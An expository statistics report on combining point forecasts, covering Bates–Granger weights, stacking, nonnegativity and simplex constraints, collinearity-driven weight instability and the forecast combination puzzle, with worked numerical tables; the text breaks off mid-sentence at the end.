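# Nonnegative weights that sum to one in forecast combination: how the constraint controls collinearity, and how it can be relaxed

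## How forecasts are combined and where the weights come from

Forecast combination is the practice of merging several forecasts of the same quantity into one. The ingredients might be two models of next quarter's economic growth, or twenty economists' guesses at inflation. The usual recipe is a weighted sum,

$$f = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_K f_K,$$

where $f_1, \dots, f_K$ are the individual forecasts and $w_1, \dots, w_K$ are the combination weights. The forecasts here are point forecasts: each is a single number, as opposed to a probability distribution over the values the quantity might take. If every weight is $1/K$, the recipe is the simple average. Any other choice needs some reason to trust one forecast more than another, and forecasters normally look for that reason in how the forecasts did in the past.

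Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in their review *Forecast combinations*, begin the history of the field with Francis Galton. At a 1906 contest to guess the weight of an ox, he found that the average of 787 guesses was very nearly right. They also describe the "forecast combination puzzle", the finding that a simple average often beats weights estimated by sophisticated methods, which should, with enough data, be better. Equal weights are therefore the benchmark, and they are hard to beat.

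### Forecast errors

In an invented example, two forecasters, A and B, predict a firm's monthly sales (in thousands) for five months. The error is the outcome minus the forecast, so a positive error means the forecast was too low.

| Month | Outcome | Forecast A | Forecast B | Error of A | Error of B | Error of the simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 18 | 19 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 23 | 24 | 24 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
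| 3 | 25 | 24 | 22 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 22 | 24 | 22 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | 26 | 26 | 24 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Mean squared error | | | | 2 | 3 | 1.85 |

Bias is the average error. A has a bias of 0 and B has a bias of 1, so B's forecasts are a thousand units too low on average. Variance is the average squared distance of the errors from their mean, and it is 2 for both. The mean squared forecast error (MSFE) is the average squared error, which equals the squared bias plus the variance. For B, it is 1 + 2 = 3.

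A has a lower MSFE than B, but the simple average of the two does better still, with an MSFE of 1.85, even though including B adds a bias of 0.5. The gain comes from the variance, which falls from 2 to 1.6 because the errors partly cancel. How much they cancel depends on their correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely the two sets of errors move together. Here it is 0.6. If it were 1 and everything else stayed the same, nothing would cancel. The average would have a variance of 2 and a bias of 0.5, so its MSFE would be 2.25, worse than A's.

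### Weights from past errors

An equal split is not the best one for these five months. Economists used the forecast errors to find better weights. Clive Granger, the econometrician who did most to start this literature, recounts its origins in *Combining Forecasts* (2001). In 1963 Barnard compared the then-new Box–Jenkins procedure with the older exponentially weighted moving average and found Box–Jenkins superior. But the simple average of the two did better than either, and the obvious next step was to ask whether a weighted average would do better still.

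Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers. They argued against discarding the worse forecast when the aim is to predict well, because it nearly always contains some independent information. It may use variables that the other forecast omits, or be based on a different assumption about the form of the relationship between the variables. They warned that in the second case combining does not always beat the better forecast. They chose the weights that minimise the variance of the combined forecast's error.

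For two forecasts the answer fits on one line. Write $a$ and $b$ for the mean squared errors of A and B, and $c$ for the average product of their errors. Among weights that add up to one, the best weight on A is

$$w_A = \frac{b - c}{a + b - 2c}.$$

In the table $a = 2$, $b = 3$ and $c = 1.2$, which gives A a weight of 1.8/2.6, or about 0.69, and B the remaining 0.31. The MSFE drops to 1.75. In 1974, Newbold and Granger extended the method to any number of forecasts, with weights $w = \Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1} / (\mathbf{1}'\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1})$, where $\Sigma$ is the matrix of error variances and covariances and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones.

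$\Sigma$ is unknown, so forecasters have to estimate it from past errors. Wang and colleagues point out that this estimate can be quite unstable when the errors are highly correlated. Bates and Granger had already suggested a cruder alternative, which ignores the correlations and weights each forecast in inverse proportion to its mean squared error. In the example, this gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and an MSFE of 1.78, only slightly above the minimum.

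According to Granger, he and Bates made the weights add to one to keep the combined forecast unbiased. They assumed that each forecast was unbiased, and a combination whose weights add to one is then unbiased too.

Regression offers a different way to the same numbers. Weiss, Raviv and Roetzer (2018), in *Forecast Combinations in R using the ForecastComb Package*, credit the idea to Crane and Crotty in 1967 and its success to Granger and Ramanathan (1984), in *Improved methods of combining forecasts*. One treats the past outcomes as the thing to explain and the past forecasts as the explanatory variables, and the fitted coefficients are the weights. Granger and Ramanathan considered three versions:

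- no constant term, with weights that must add to one;
- no constant term, with weights free;
- a constant term, with weights free.

The version with weights that add to one reproduces the Bates–Granger weights exactly, and it takes one line to see why. If $\sum_k w_k = 1$, then

$$y - \sum_k w_k f_k = \sum_k w_k (y - f_k),$$

so the error of the combination is just the weighted sum of the individual errors, and minimising its square over past data is the Bates–Granger problem again. Granger and Ramanathan themselves preferred the version with a constant and free weights, since the constant soaks up any bias in the individual forecasts. Clemen (1986), in *Linear constraints and the efficiency of combined forecasts*, soon replied that restrictions can still pay off in prediction.

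### Stacking

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers arrived at the same regression from a different problem. An economist combining published forecasts already has a record of predictions made before the outcomes were known, but a statistician with one dataset and five candidate models has to construct one.

The tempting shortcut is to fit every model to all the data, collect the fitted values, and regress the outcomes on those. It goes badly wrong. Chen, Klusowski and Tan (2023), in *Error Reduction from Stacked Regressions*, observe that weights chosen this way land entirely on the most complex model. The reason is easiest to see when the models are nested least-squares regressions, each containing all the variables of the one before. Let $\hat f_M$ be the fitted values of the largest. Its residuals are orthogonal to everything the smaller models can produce, so for any weights

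$$\Big\| y - \sum_k w_k \hat f_k \Big\|^2 = \| y - \hat f_M \|^2 + \Big\| \hat f_M - \sum_k w_k \hat f_k \Big\|^2 .$$

The weights affect only the last term, and putting a weight of one on the largest model makes that term zero, whether the model's extra variables are informative or pure noise. In the extreme case, a model that is just a look-up table of the data reproduces every past outcome perfectly and would get all the weight, but it gives no information about a new case.

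Stacking gets round this by scoring each model only on data that the model has not seen. The procedure goes like this:

1. Set aside one part of the data, which may be a single observation.
2. Fit every model to the rest.
3. Predict the part set aside with each model, and write the predictions down.
4. Put that part back, set aside the next one, and carry on until every observation has a held-out prediction from every model.
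5. Regress the outcomes on the held-out predictions. The coefficients are the weights.
6. Refit every model to the full data, and apply the weights to the predictions of these refitted models.

In symbols, if $\hat f_k^{(-i)}(x_i)$ is model $k$'s prediction for observation $i$ after fitting without that observation, the weights solve

$$\hat w = \arg\min_w \sum_i \Big( y_i - \sum_k w_k \hat f_k^{(-i)}(x_i) \Big)^2 .$$

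David Wolpert introduced the idea in *Stacked Generalization* (1992), which illustrates it with five data points from a function that adds three inputs. Wolpert holds out one point, such as the inputs (1, 2, 0) with the answer 3, and trains two methods on the other four. If they guess 2.6 and 3.3 for the missing answer (these two numbers are invented), those guesses and the correct answer form one row of a new dataset. Repeating this for each point gives five rows, from which a further method, which Wolpert calls the "level 1" generalizer, learns to turn a pair of guesses into an answer.

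Wolpert did not require this further method to be a regression. If it picks the column of guesses with the smallest error, stacking reduces to selection by cross-validation, which chooses the one model that predicts held-out data best. If it averages the columns, stacking gives the simple average. He called both choices "extraordinarily dumb" and expected something more sophisticated to do better, which seems a little at odds with the forecast combination puzzle. He also acknowledged that much of the design was still "black art".

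Leo Breiman made the idea specific in *Stacked Regressions* (1996) by using a linear regression as the final step. According to Ting and Witten's *Issues in Stacked Generalization* (1999), he combined regression trees of different sizes, or linear regressions with different numbers of variables, by least squares with no negative coefficients allowed. This constraint turned out to matter a good deal.

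When data arrive in time order, leaving out March and fitting to everything else would let a model use April's data to predict March. Forecasters therefore fit each model to the data up to some date, forecast the next value, move the date forward and repeat, using either all past observations or only a recent window. This produces the same kind of table, with held-out predictions in the columns and outcomes alongside, and the economists' problem is then the same as Breiman's.

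### The sets of allowed weights

Both traditions end in a least-squares problem, and the analyst has to decide which weights the regression may choose from. Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025) set out the common choices in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging*. For two forecasts, we can draw these allowed sets of weights on a graph with $w_1$ on the horizontal axis and $w_2$ on the vertical axis, where each pair of weights is a point.

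- **Unrestricted weights** fill the whole plane. The pair (5, −4) is as admissible as (0.5, 0.5).
- **The sum-to-one constraint** leaves a straight line that slopes down through (0, 1) and (1, 0). The line has no ends, and (5, −4) is still on it.
- **The nonnegativity constraint** leaves the upper-right quadrant, including its edges. The pair (5, −4) is gone, but (0.9, 0.9) is allowed. (Zou and colleagues cap each weight at one as well, which cuts the quadrant down to a square.)
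- **The simplex constraint** imposes both rules and leaves only the segment of the line between (0, 1) and (1, 0).

Each end of the segment puts all the weight on one forecast, and the midpoint is the simple average. With three forecasts the segment becomes a triangle, with a single forecast at each corner and equal weights at the center. The simplex is the only one of the four sets on which weights cannot grow without limit.

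In the sales example, least squares without a constant or any restriction on the weights gives 0.52 and 0.50, with an MSFE of 1.64. Because these weights sum to 1.02, they raise the combined forecast enough to offset most of B's tendency to run low. Requiring the weights to sum to one gives the earlier weights of 0.69 and 0.31, with an MSFE of 1.75. Neither pair contains a negative weight, so the nonnegativity constraint does not change either one.

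The plane contains the line, so the free regression cannot do worse on the five months used to estimate the weights. Its 1.64 against 1.75 is therefore not evidence in favour of free weights. A forecaster cares about month six, and five months of data give very little indication of which pair will do better then.

The sum-to-one weights have an explicit formula, whereas the nonnegative and simplex weights generally need a numerical optimiser. This calculation is routine, and Weiss and colleagues do it with a standard quadratic-programming function.

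According to Zou and colleagues, most combination methods in use keep their weights on the simplex. Some do so without an explicit constraint, including the simple average and the Bates–Granger weights that ignore correlations. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018) write in *Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* that the simplex constraint is the most widely used regularisation in the stacking of point predictions, and that its purpose is to overcome potential problems with multicollinearity. Regularisation means restricting or penalising an estimate so that it varies less from sample to sample, though this introduces some bias. Multicollinearity, or collinearity, is a near-exact linear relation among the forecasts, which makes their separate weights hard to estimate from the data.

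The rest of this report examines that claim. It seems right that the constraint is popular, but the stated purpose is less accurate, at least historically, because Bates and Granger made their weights sum to one to avoid bias, not to control collinearity. It is also not obvious that both rules are needed. Yao and colleagues report Breiman's claim that nonnegativity alone is enough to guarantee a solution. They also note dissent from Bertrand Clarke, who studied the case where none of the candidate models is correct in *Comparing Bayes Model Averaging and Stacking* (2003) and suggested relaxing the simplex constraint to make stacking more flexible.

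## Why similar forecasts make the weights unstable

The usual argument for restricting the weights is that collinearity among the forecasts makes the weights unstable, which harms the combined forecast. An example with two forecasts is enough to show that the argument is right about the weights but partly wrong about the harm.

### The best weight for two forecasts

Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be unbiased forecasts whose errors $e_1$ and $e_2$ have standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and correlation $\rho$. With a weight of $w$ on $f_1$ and $1-w$ on $f_2$, the combined error is $w e_1 + (1-w) e_2$, and its variance is

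$$w^2\sigma_1^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_2^2 + 2w(1-w)\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_2^2 - \rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}.$$

This is the Bates–Granger weight from the sales example, with the average product of the errors written as $\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2$. The denominator is the variance of $e_1 - e_2$, which equals the variance of $f_1 - f_2$, the gap between the forecasts, because the outcome cancels. If the forecasts are similar, both the numerator and the denominator of $w^*$ are small.

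The table gives $w^*$, the best weight on forecast 1, when $\sigma_2 = 1$.

| $\sigma_1$ | $\rho = 0.5$ | $\rho = 0.95$ | $\rho = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.05 | 0.45 | 0.02 | −1.68 |
| 1.10 | 0.41 | −0.38 | −2.78 |
| 1.20 | 0.32 | −0.88 | −2.94 |

At a correlation of 0.5, small differences in accuracy hardly change the weight. At 0.95, a forecast whose typical error is 5% larger than its rival's loses nearly all its weight. At 0.99, the same 5% difference moves its weight from 0.5 to −1.68.

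With $\rho = 1$ the formula reduces to $w^* = -\sigma_2/(\sigma_1 - \sigma_2)$, which has no limit as the two standard deviations approach each other. If $\sigma_2 = 1$, the best weight is −100 when $\sigma_1 = 1.01$ and +100 when $\sigma_1 = 0.99$. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, map the surface of optimal weights and find this discontinuity at $\rho = 1$ and $\sigma_1 = \sigma_2$. At that point the two errors are identical, so every weight gives the same combined error.

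### When a negative weight is right

The numerator is negative when $\rho > \sigma_2/\sigma_1$, so only the less accurate forecast can get a negative weight. Equivalently, $\rho\sigma_1/\sigma_2 > 1$, where the left-hand side is the slope from regressing $e_1$ on $e_2$. A negative weight on forecast 1 is therefore right when, if forecast 2 misses by one unit, forecast 1 misses on average by more than one unit in the same direction.

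In the extreme case, forecast 1's error is always exactly twice forecast 2's. Suppose the outcome is 10 and the forecasts are $f_1 = 6$ and $f_2 = 8$. The best weights are −1 on forecast 1 and 2 on forecast 2, which give $2 \times 8 - 6 = 10$. An average with nonnegative weights lies between the two forecasts, so it cannot reach 10. Radchenko and colleagues rearrange the combination as $f_2 + |w^*|(f_2 - f_1)$, which starts from the better forecast and moves away from the worse one in proportion to the gap between them.

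If forecast 1 is forecast 2 plus unrelated noise, the slope is exactly 1 and the best weight on forecast 1 is zero. Forecast 1 is worse here too, but the difference between the two forecasts contains no information about the direction of forecast 2's error.

Forecasters often miss on the same side because of an event that nobody could have foreseen. Such a shock adds the same amount to $\sigma_1^2$, $\sigma_2^2$ and $\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2$, and the additions cancel in both the numerator and the denominator of $w^*$. Elliott (2011), in *Forecast Combination when Outcomes are Difficult to Predict*, proves the same for any number of forecasts. A shared shock can therefore push the correlation close to 1 without giving any reason for a negative weight. A negative weight requires errors that the forecasters could have avoided and that one of them makes in a stronger form. Radchenko and colleagues'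 statement that negative weights typically emerge when forecasts over- or underestimate the outcome together is a little imprecise, because it doesn't separate these errors from shared shocks.

Negative weights can also be optimal for several forecasts at once. For three forecasts with error variances of 1, 3 and 5 and all correlations at 0.9, Radchenko and colleagues calculate optimal weights of 1.6, −0.2 and −0.4. They also find that high correlation is not strictly necessary for negative weights. If past errors suggest that two forecasts will be too low next time, the first by 3 units and the second by 1, and the remaining errors are uncorrelated with variance 1, minimising the MSFE gives the first forecast a weight of −1/6.

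### How far the estimate strays

All of this assumes that we know $\sigma_1$, $\sigma_2$ and $\rho$. In practice the weight comes from a regression on $T$ past periods. If the weights sum to one, we can write that regression with a single explanatory variable:

$$y - f_2 = w(f_1 - f_2) + \text{error}.$$

The only information about $w$ comes from periods in which the forecasts disagreed. The usual large-sample formula for a regression coefficient gives

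$$\mathrm{var}(\hat w) \approx \frac{\sigma_c^2}{T\,\mathrm{var}(f_1 - f_2)},$$

where $\sigma_c^2$ is the error variance of the best combination.

Suppose two forecasts each have error variance 1, their errors have correlation $\rho = 0.95$, and the weight is estimated from 40 past periods. The true weight is 0.5, so the best combination is the simple average, which has error variance $(1 + 0.95)/2 = 0.975$. The difference between the forecasts has variance $2(1 - 0.95) = 0.1$. So $\mathrm{var}(\hat w)$ is $0.975/(40 \times 0.1) = 0.244$, and the standard error is 0.49. If the estimate is roughly normal, it falls outside the range from 0 to 1 about 31% of the time. With $\rho = 0.5$, the standard error would be 0.14, and the estimate would almost never fall outside that range.

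A regression with a constant and free weights has the same trouble. Radchenko and colleagues give the variance of its first weight as

$$\mathrm{var}(\hat w_1) = \frac{1}{T}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{var}(e_c)}{\mathrm{var}(f_1)},$$

where $e_c$ is the error of the combination and $\rho$ is now the correlation between the forecasts themselves. They credit the discovery of this effect to Winkler and Clemen (1992), in *Sensitivity of Weights in Combining Forecasts*. The middle factor is 1.3 at a correlation of 0.5, 10 at 0.95 and 50 at 0.99. The two estimated weights have a correlation of $-\rho$ with each other, so when one is too high, the other is usually too low by a similar amount. The data pin down the sum of the weights quite well, and it is the split between them that is uncertain. If the forecasts have equal variances and a correlation of 0.95, the variance of $\hat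 w_1 - \hat w_2$ is 39 times that of $\hat w_1 + \hat w_2$.

Clemen and Winkler (1986), in *Combining Economic Forecasts*, combined forecasts of growth in US gross national product from four large econometric models for 1971–1982. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.82 to 0.96. In one of the extreme cases the paper lists, where the weights were estimated from only five past quarters, the models predicted growth of 8.5, 7.4, 3.3 and 7.6%, and their weights were −2.36, 0.12, 3.36 and −0.11. The combined forecast was −9.0%, while actual growth was 6.8% and the simple average of the four forecasts was 6.7%.

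### What a bad weight costs

An unstable weight is not the same thing as a bad forecast. Write the estimate as $\hat w = w^* + \delta$. The combined forecast then moves by $\delta(f_1 - f_2)$, so the mistake in the weight matters only as much as the forecasts disagree. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, show that if the estimated weight is independent of the new forecasts, the variance of the combination rises by

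$$\mathrm{var}(\hat w)\,\mathrm{var}(f_1 - f_2).$$

In the example this is $0.244 \times 0.1$, or about 0.024. The forecasts typically differ by about 0.3, so a weight that is wrong by 0.5 moves the combined forecast by only about 0.15.

Now substitute the formula for $\mathrm{var}(\hat w)$. The variance of the gap cancels, and the cost is

$$\frac{\sigma_c^2}{T\,\mathrm{var}(f_1 - f_2)}\cdot\mathrm{var}(f_1 - f_2) = \frac{\sigma_c^2}{T}.$$

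In other words, estimating one weight from 40 periods raises the MSFE by about 1/40, or 2.5%, whatever the correlation. The closer the forecasts are to each other, the worse the estimate of the weight and the less it matters, and the two effects offset each other exactly. (In absolute terms the cost still depends slightly on $\rho$ through $\sigma_c^2$: it is 0.019 at a correlation of 0.5.)

The same thing happens with $K$ forecasts. If the weights sum to one, the regression has $K-1$ free coefficients and its explanatory variables are $K-1$ gaps between forecasts. Call the covariance matrix of the gaps $\Omega$. The estimated coefficients have a covariance matrix of about $\sigma_c^2\Omega^{-1}/T$, and the cost is the trace of that matrix times $\Omega$:

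$$\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\frac{\sigma_c^2}{T}\,\Omega^{-1}\Omega\right) = \sigma_c^2\,\frac{K-1}{T}.$$

Collinearity makes $\Omega^{-1}$ very large, but $\Omega$ cancels here too. For normally distributed errors and forecasts, the exact factor is $(K-1)/(T-K)$, which is close to $(K-1)/T$ when $T$ is much larger than $K$.

Some simulations in *Combining Forecasts - On Why Averaging beats Optimal Linear Weights* (Elliott and Liao, 2025) are a good test because they contain many near-duplicate forecasts. One has eight forecasts, six of them strongly correlated with one another, and 100 periods for estimating the weights. The MSFE is 1.375 with the true weights and 1.480 with estimated weights. For the estimated weights, the approximate formula gives 1.471 and the exact formula gives 1.480.

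The cancellation requires a stable relation between the forecasts and an estimated weight that is independent of the new forecasts. Claeskens and colleagues show that if the weight is correlated with the gap between the forecasts, the combination is biased even when both forecasts are unbiased, and its variance has additional terms. Including a constant in the combination corrects the bias.

### Where similarity does do harm

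If the forecasts diverge after the forecaster estimates the weight, the same error in the weight multiplies a larger gap. In the example, if the variance of the gap quadruples from 0.1 to 0.4, the MSFE added by the weight error also quadruples, from 0.024 to 0.098, or about a tenth of the total MSFE. With forecast error variances still at 1, the correlation only has to fall from 0.95 to 0.8 for this to happen. If the correlation starts at 0.5, the variance of the gap would have to rise from 1 to 4 to quadruple, which would require perfectly negatively correlated errors. Divergence after estimation is a concern for models that agree in calm years but split in a recession.

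The number of forecasts also matters, because near-duplicates are easy to collect and each one adds a coefficient to estimate but little new information. With 20 forecasts and 40 past periods, the exact factor is 19/20, so estimation nearly doubles the MSFE. With four forecasts and five periods, as in Clemen and Winkler's extreme cases, the factor is 3, so the MSFE quadruples.

Clemen and Winkler's main comparison used 20 past quarters, which makes the factor 3/16. If equal weights were the best, the simple average should have an MSFE about 16% below that of the estimated weights. They found an average reduction of 17.6% across two variables (nominal and real growth) and four horizons. The agreement may be partly luck, since the eight comparisons cover the same years, but it suggests that estimation error can account for most of the difference.

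The most important problem is that similar forecasts leave little to gain. For two equally good forecasts with error variance 1, the best combination has an MSFE of $(1+\rho)/2$:

| | $\rho = 0.5$ | $\rho = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|
| Either forecast alone | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Simple average | 0.750 | 0.975 |
| Estimated weight, 40 periods | 0.769 | 0.999 |

The loss from estimating the weight is about 0.02 in both columns. It removes a small part of the benefit of combining at a correlation of 0.5 and nearly all of it at 0.95. Restricting the estimated weight to between 0 and 1 would roughly halve the loss in the second column.

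### The forecast combination puzzle

Stock and Watson named the forecast combination puzzle in 2004, after finding that the simple average was among the best methods for combining forecasts of output growth in seven countries. With two forecasts, using equal weights instead of the best weight $w^*$ raises the mean squared error by $(w^* - \tfrac12)^2\,\mathrm{var}(f_1 - f_2)$, and using an estimated weight $\hat w$ raises it by $\mathrm{var}(\hat w)\,\mathrm{var}(f_1 - f_2)$. So estimating the weight beats averaging only if the best weight is more than one standard error away from 0.5. When the standard error is 0.49, the best weight has to be below 0.01 or above 0.99.

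The true weight can be negative, as in the first table, where it is −0.38 when $\rho = 0.95$ and $\sigma_1 = 1.1$. In that case, the simple average has an MSFE of 1.075, and a weight estimated from 40 periods lowers it to about 1.008. But forecast 2 alone has an MSFE of 1, so using it alone is more accurate than estimating the negative weight.

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attributed the puzzle to this kind of estimation error, using simulations and a reanalysis of one of Stock and Watson's datasets. As Claeskens and colleagues quote them, Smith and Wallis expected the simple average to be more accurate than estimated weights. According to Wang and colleagues, this conclusion concerns cases where the best weights are nearly equal. Smith and Wallis also concluded that a forecaster who does estimate weights should ignore the covariances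 between forecast errors, and that the simple average's advantage in the Stock and Watson example was too small to matter in practice.

Claeskens and colleagues then showed theoretically that the textbook guarantee that the optimal combination is at least as good as every individual forecast holds when the weights are fixed but fails when they are estimated. Their formula is still the standard account, and *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) uses it to explain why estimated weights so often do worse than the simple average.

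Estimation error of 2 or 3% can explain the puzzle only if the possible gain from optimal weights is no larger than that. Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, calculated how large the gain can be. Equal weights are exactly optimal whenever all rows of the error covariance matrix have the same sum, which is true of many matrices. For the opposite extreme, Elliott assumed equal error variances, no negative correlations and no negative optimal weights, and found that the simple average has an MSFE at most 1/9 (11%) above the optimum for three forecasts and 25% above it for four.

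These limits come from an odd situation in which two forecasts have uncorrelated errors, the others are copies of each other, and the best combination is the average of the first two. If the errors of those two have a correlation of 0.4, which is still low for economic forecasts, the 11% falls below 5%. The extremes are larger with more forecasts. For ten, Elliott reports a case in which averaging more than doubles the MSFE, but it requires four uncorrelated forecasts and six that are copies of each other.

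Elliott and Liao looked at typical cases by drawing random correlation matrices under the same restrictions, with an unforecastable shock as large as each forecaster's own error. Most of the possible gains were below 5%. With seven forecasts and 100 periods, the loss from estimating the weights is 6%, which was larger than nearly all the possible gains. With 200 periods, the estimation loss was still larger than 90% of them.

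This result depends heavily on the restrictions. With two forecasts, equal variances make the simple average optimal. If instead $\rho = 0.99$, $\sigma_1 = 1.1$ and $\sigma_2 = 1$, the simple average has an MSFE of 1.097 and the best combination 0.752, and 40 periods would be plenty to exploit the difference. Elliott justifies the restrictions with the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, where error variances are similar across forecasters and nearly all correlations are positive. But standard deviations that differ by 10% are also similar, and that difference matters when the correlation is very high.

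Averaging still does fairly well in the survey data. Elliott took 9,015 groups of three forecasters of real GDP, estimated weights on the first two thirds of each group's shared record and tested them on the rest. Averaging beat the estimated weights in 64% of the groups. Elliott and Liao repeated the exercise with 6,648 groups that shared more than 40 quarters, and averaging won in about half. This fits the expectation that estimated weights do better with longer records, but the same forecasters appear in many groups, so the groups are far from thousands of independent tests.

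The shared shock leaves the best weights unchanged, but it adds the same amount to the MSFE of every combination, so the relative gain from good weights shrinks. Elliott's paper on outcomes that are hard to predict simulates three forecasts whose best weights are 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125. When the shock has a standard deviation of 1, averaging has an MSFE 26% above that of estimated weights. At a standard deviation of 3 the difference is 2%, and at 4 averaging has a slightly lower MSFE. Even at 4, a statistical test rejects equal weights in 36% of the simulations, so a forecaster can have good evidence that the weights should be unequal and still gain nothing by estimating them.

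*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) focuses on the tests that forecasters use to compare methods. It argues that when two combinations use the same forecasts, the variability of the forecasts easily hides differences due to the weights, so standard tests of accuracy cannot distinguish estimated weights from equal ones. This fits the arithmetic above, since the MSFE is flat around its minimum and an error of order $1/\sqrt T$ in the weight changes the MSFE only by order $1/T$.

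The simple average is still not safe in general. Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, point out that in many published comparisons someone had already removed the poor forecasts, and that researchers have little reason to publicize cases where averaging failed. They also distinguish between trying to match the best individual forecast, whose identity is unknown, and trying to beat all the individual forecasts with the best combination. Any method loses some accuracy relative to its target, and the unavoidable loss is larger for the second aim. With $K$ forecasts and $T$ periods, where $T$ is larger than $K^2$, this loss is of order $\log(K)/T$ for the first aim and $K\log(1+T/K)/T$ for the second, ignoring constants. For 10 forecasts and 200 periods, these expressions equal 0.012 and 0.15.

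They also give an example in which the simple average stays less accurate than one of its component forecasts, no matter how long the record is. One forecast uses the correct model, which has a single predictor, and the other is the historical mean. If the predictor accounts for as much variance as the noise does, the MSFE of the simple average ends up 25% above that of the first forecast.

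## What requiring nonnegative weights does

The most direct way to rule out a set of weights like −2.36, 0.12, 3.36 and −0.11 is to forbid the negative ones. The regression then picks the weights that fit past outcomes best among those that are zero or larger:

$$\min_w \sum_t \Big(y_t - \sum_k w_k f_{kt}\Big)^2 \quad\text{subject to } w_k \ge 0 \text{ for every } k.$$

Nonnegative least squares fits the combination weights by least squares but allows none below zero. It sets no upper limit, so a weight of 3.36 is possible. But a very large positive weight usually needs large negative weights to offset it, so ruling out negative weights also limits the large positive ones.

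### Why some weights become exactly zero

Ordinary least squares chooses the weights so that the residuals $r_t = y_t - \sum_k w_k f_{kt}$ satisfy $\sum_t f_{kt} r_t = 0$ for every forecast. If this sum were positive for some forecast, raising its weight a little would reduce the squared error. If it were negative, lowering the weight would. Under the constraint, a weight that is already zero cannot go any lower, so the conditions become:

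- $\sum_t f_{kt} r_t = 0$ for every forecast with a positive weight;
- $\sum_t f_{kt} r_t \le 0$ for every forecast with a weight of zero.

The squared error is a parabola as a function of one weight. If its minimum is at a negative weight, whether −0.1 or −3, the permitted weight with the lowest error is exactly 0. Many different datasets therefore produce a weight of exactly zero, which an unconstrained regression practically never does.

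Zou and colleagues show that if the free regression has a unique solution with a negative weight, the constrained regression gives at least one forecast zero weight. If all the constrained weights were positive, every sum above would be zero, and the constrained and free solutions would be the same. The forecast with zero weight need not be the one that had the negative weight. In an invented example, three forecasts, measured as deviations from their means, each have variance 1. Forecasts 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.5, and each has a correlation of 0.8 with forecast 3. The outcome has variance 2, and its covariances with the three forecasts are 1.00, 0.55 and 1.12.

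| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free regression | −0.10 | −1.00 | 2.00 | 0.41 |
| Free regression, then trimming at zero | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.52 |
| Nonnegative least squares | 0.29 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.72 |

Forecast 1 has a negative weight in the free regression but a positive one once forecast 2 is removed. Trimming the negative weights after estimation drops forecast 1 anyway, and it leaves forecast 3 with a weight of 2 that made sense only alongside the negative weights. Rescaling the remaining weight to 1 removes most of the error that trimming added and brings the error down to 0.76.

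There is no formula for the constrained weights, because we do not know in advance which of them will be zero. Twenty forecasts have about a million possible subsets. Ting and Witten used an algorithm by Lawson and Hanson that needs to visit only a few of them:

1. Start with every weight at zero, so that the residuals are the outcomes themselves.
2. For each forecast left out, compute the average product of the forecast and the residuals. Stop if none is positive.
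3. Admit the forecast with the largest product, and refit the admitted forecasts by ordinary least squares.
4. If the refit makes a weight negative, move from the old weights towards the new ones only until the first weight reaches zero. Drop that forecast and refit. When no weight is negative, return to step 2.

In the example, the products start at 1.00, 0.55 and 1.12, so forecast 3 enters with a weight of 1.12. The products for forecasts 1 and 2 are then 0.10 and −0.35, so forecast 1 enters. The weights become 0.29 on forecast 1 and 0.89 on forecast 3. The product for forecast 2 is now −0.31, so the algorithm stops. Each pass lowers the squared error, so the algorithm never fits the same subset twice and always finishes.

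Forecast 2 has a correlation of 0.39 with the outcome and still gets no weight. Even a useful forecast gets zero weight if adding a positive amount of it to the others doesn't help.

### What the constraint saves

With two forecasts and weights that sum to one, the squared error is a parabola in the single weight $w$. So if the estimate of $w$ falls outside the range from 0 to 1, requiring nonnegative weights moves it to the nearer endpoint.

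In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.95 and 40 past periods, clipping the estimated weight to between zero and one cuts its variance from 0.244 to 0.128. Estimation then adds 0.013 to the MSFE instead of 0.024, so the total falls from 0.999 to 0.988.

That example is favorable to the constraint because the best weight is in the middle of the permitted range. The next table repeats the calculation with less accurate versions of forecast 1, again treating the estimate as normally distributed. Forecast 2 alone has an MSFE of 1 in every case.

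| $\sigma_1$ | Best weight on forecast 1 | 40 periods, free | 40 periods, constrained | 200 periods, free | 200 periods, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| 1.05 | 0.02 | 1.025 | 1.012 | 1.005 | 1.002 |
| 1.10 | −0.38 | 1.008 | 1.007 | 0.988 | 1.000 |
| 1.20 | −0.88 | 0.899 | 1.000 | 0.882 | 1.000 |

In the third row the constraint rules out the best weight, which is −0.38, yet with 40 periods it does no harm, because it adds about as much error through bias as it removes in sampling error. With 200 periods there is less sampling error to remove, and the free weight does about 1% better. In the last row the free weight does clearly better even with 40 periods.

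The constraint also removes the cancellation that made the MSFE added by estimation independent of the correlation. If $\rho$ rises from 0.95 to 0.99 in the first row, the unconstrained estimate still adds about 0.025 to the MSFE. The error in the constrained weight is bounded, so the amount it adds falls to 0.004.

With any number of forecasts, weights on the simplex satisfy

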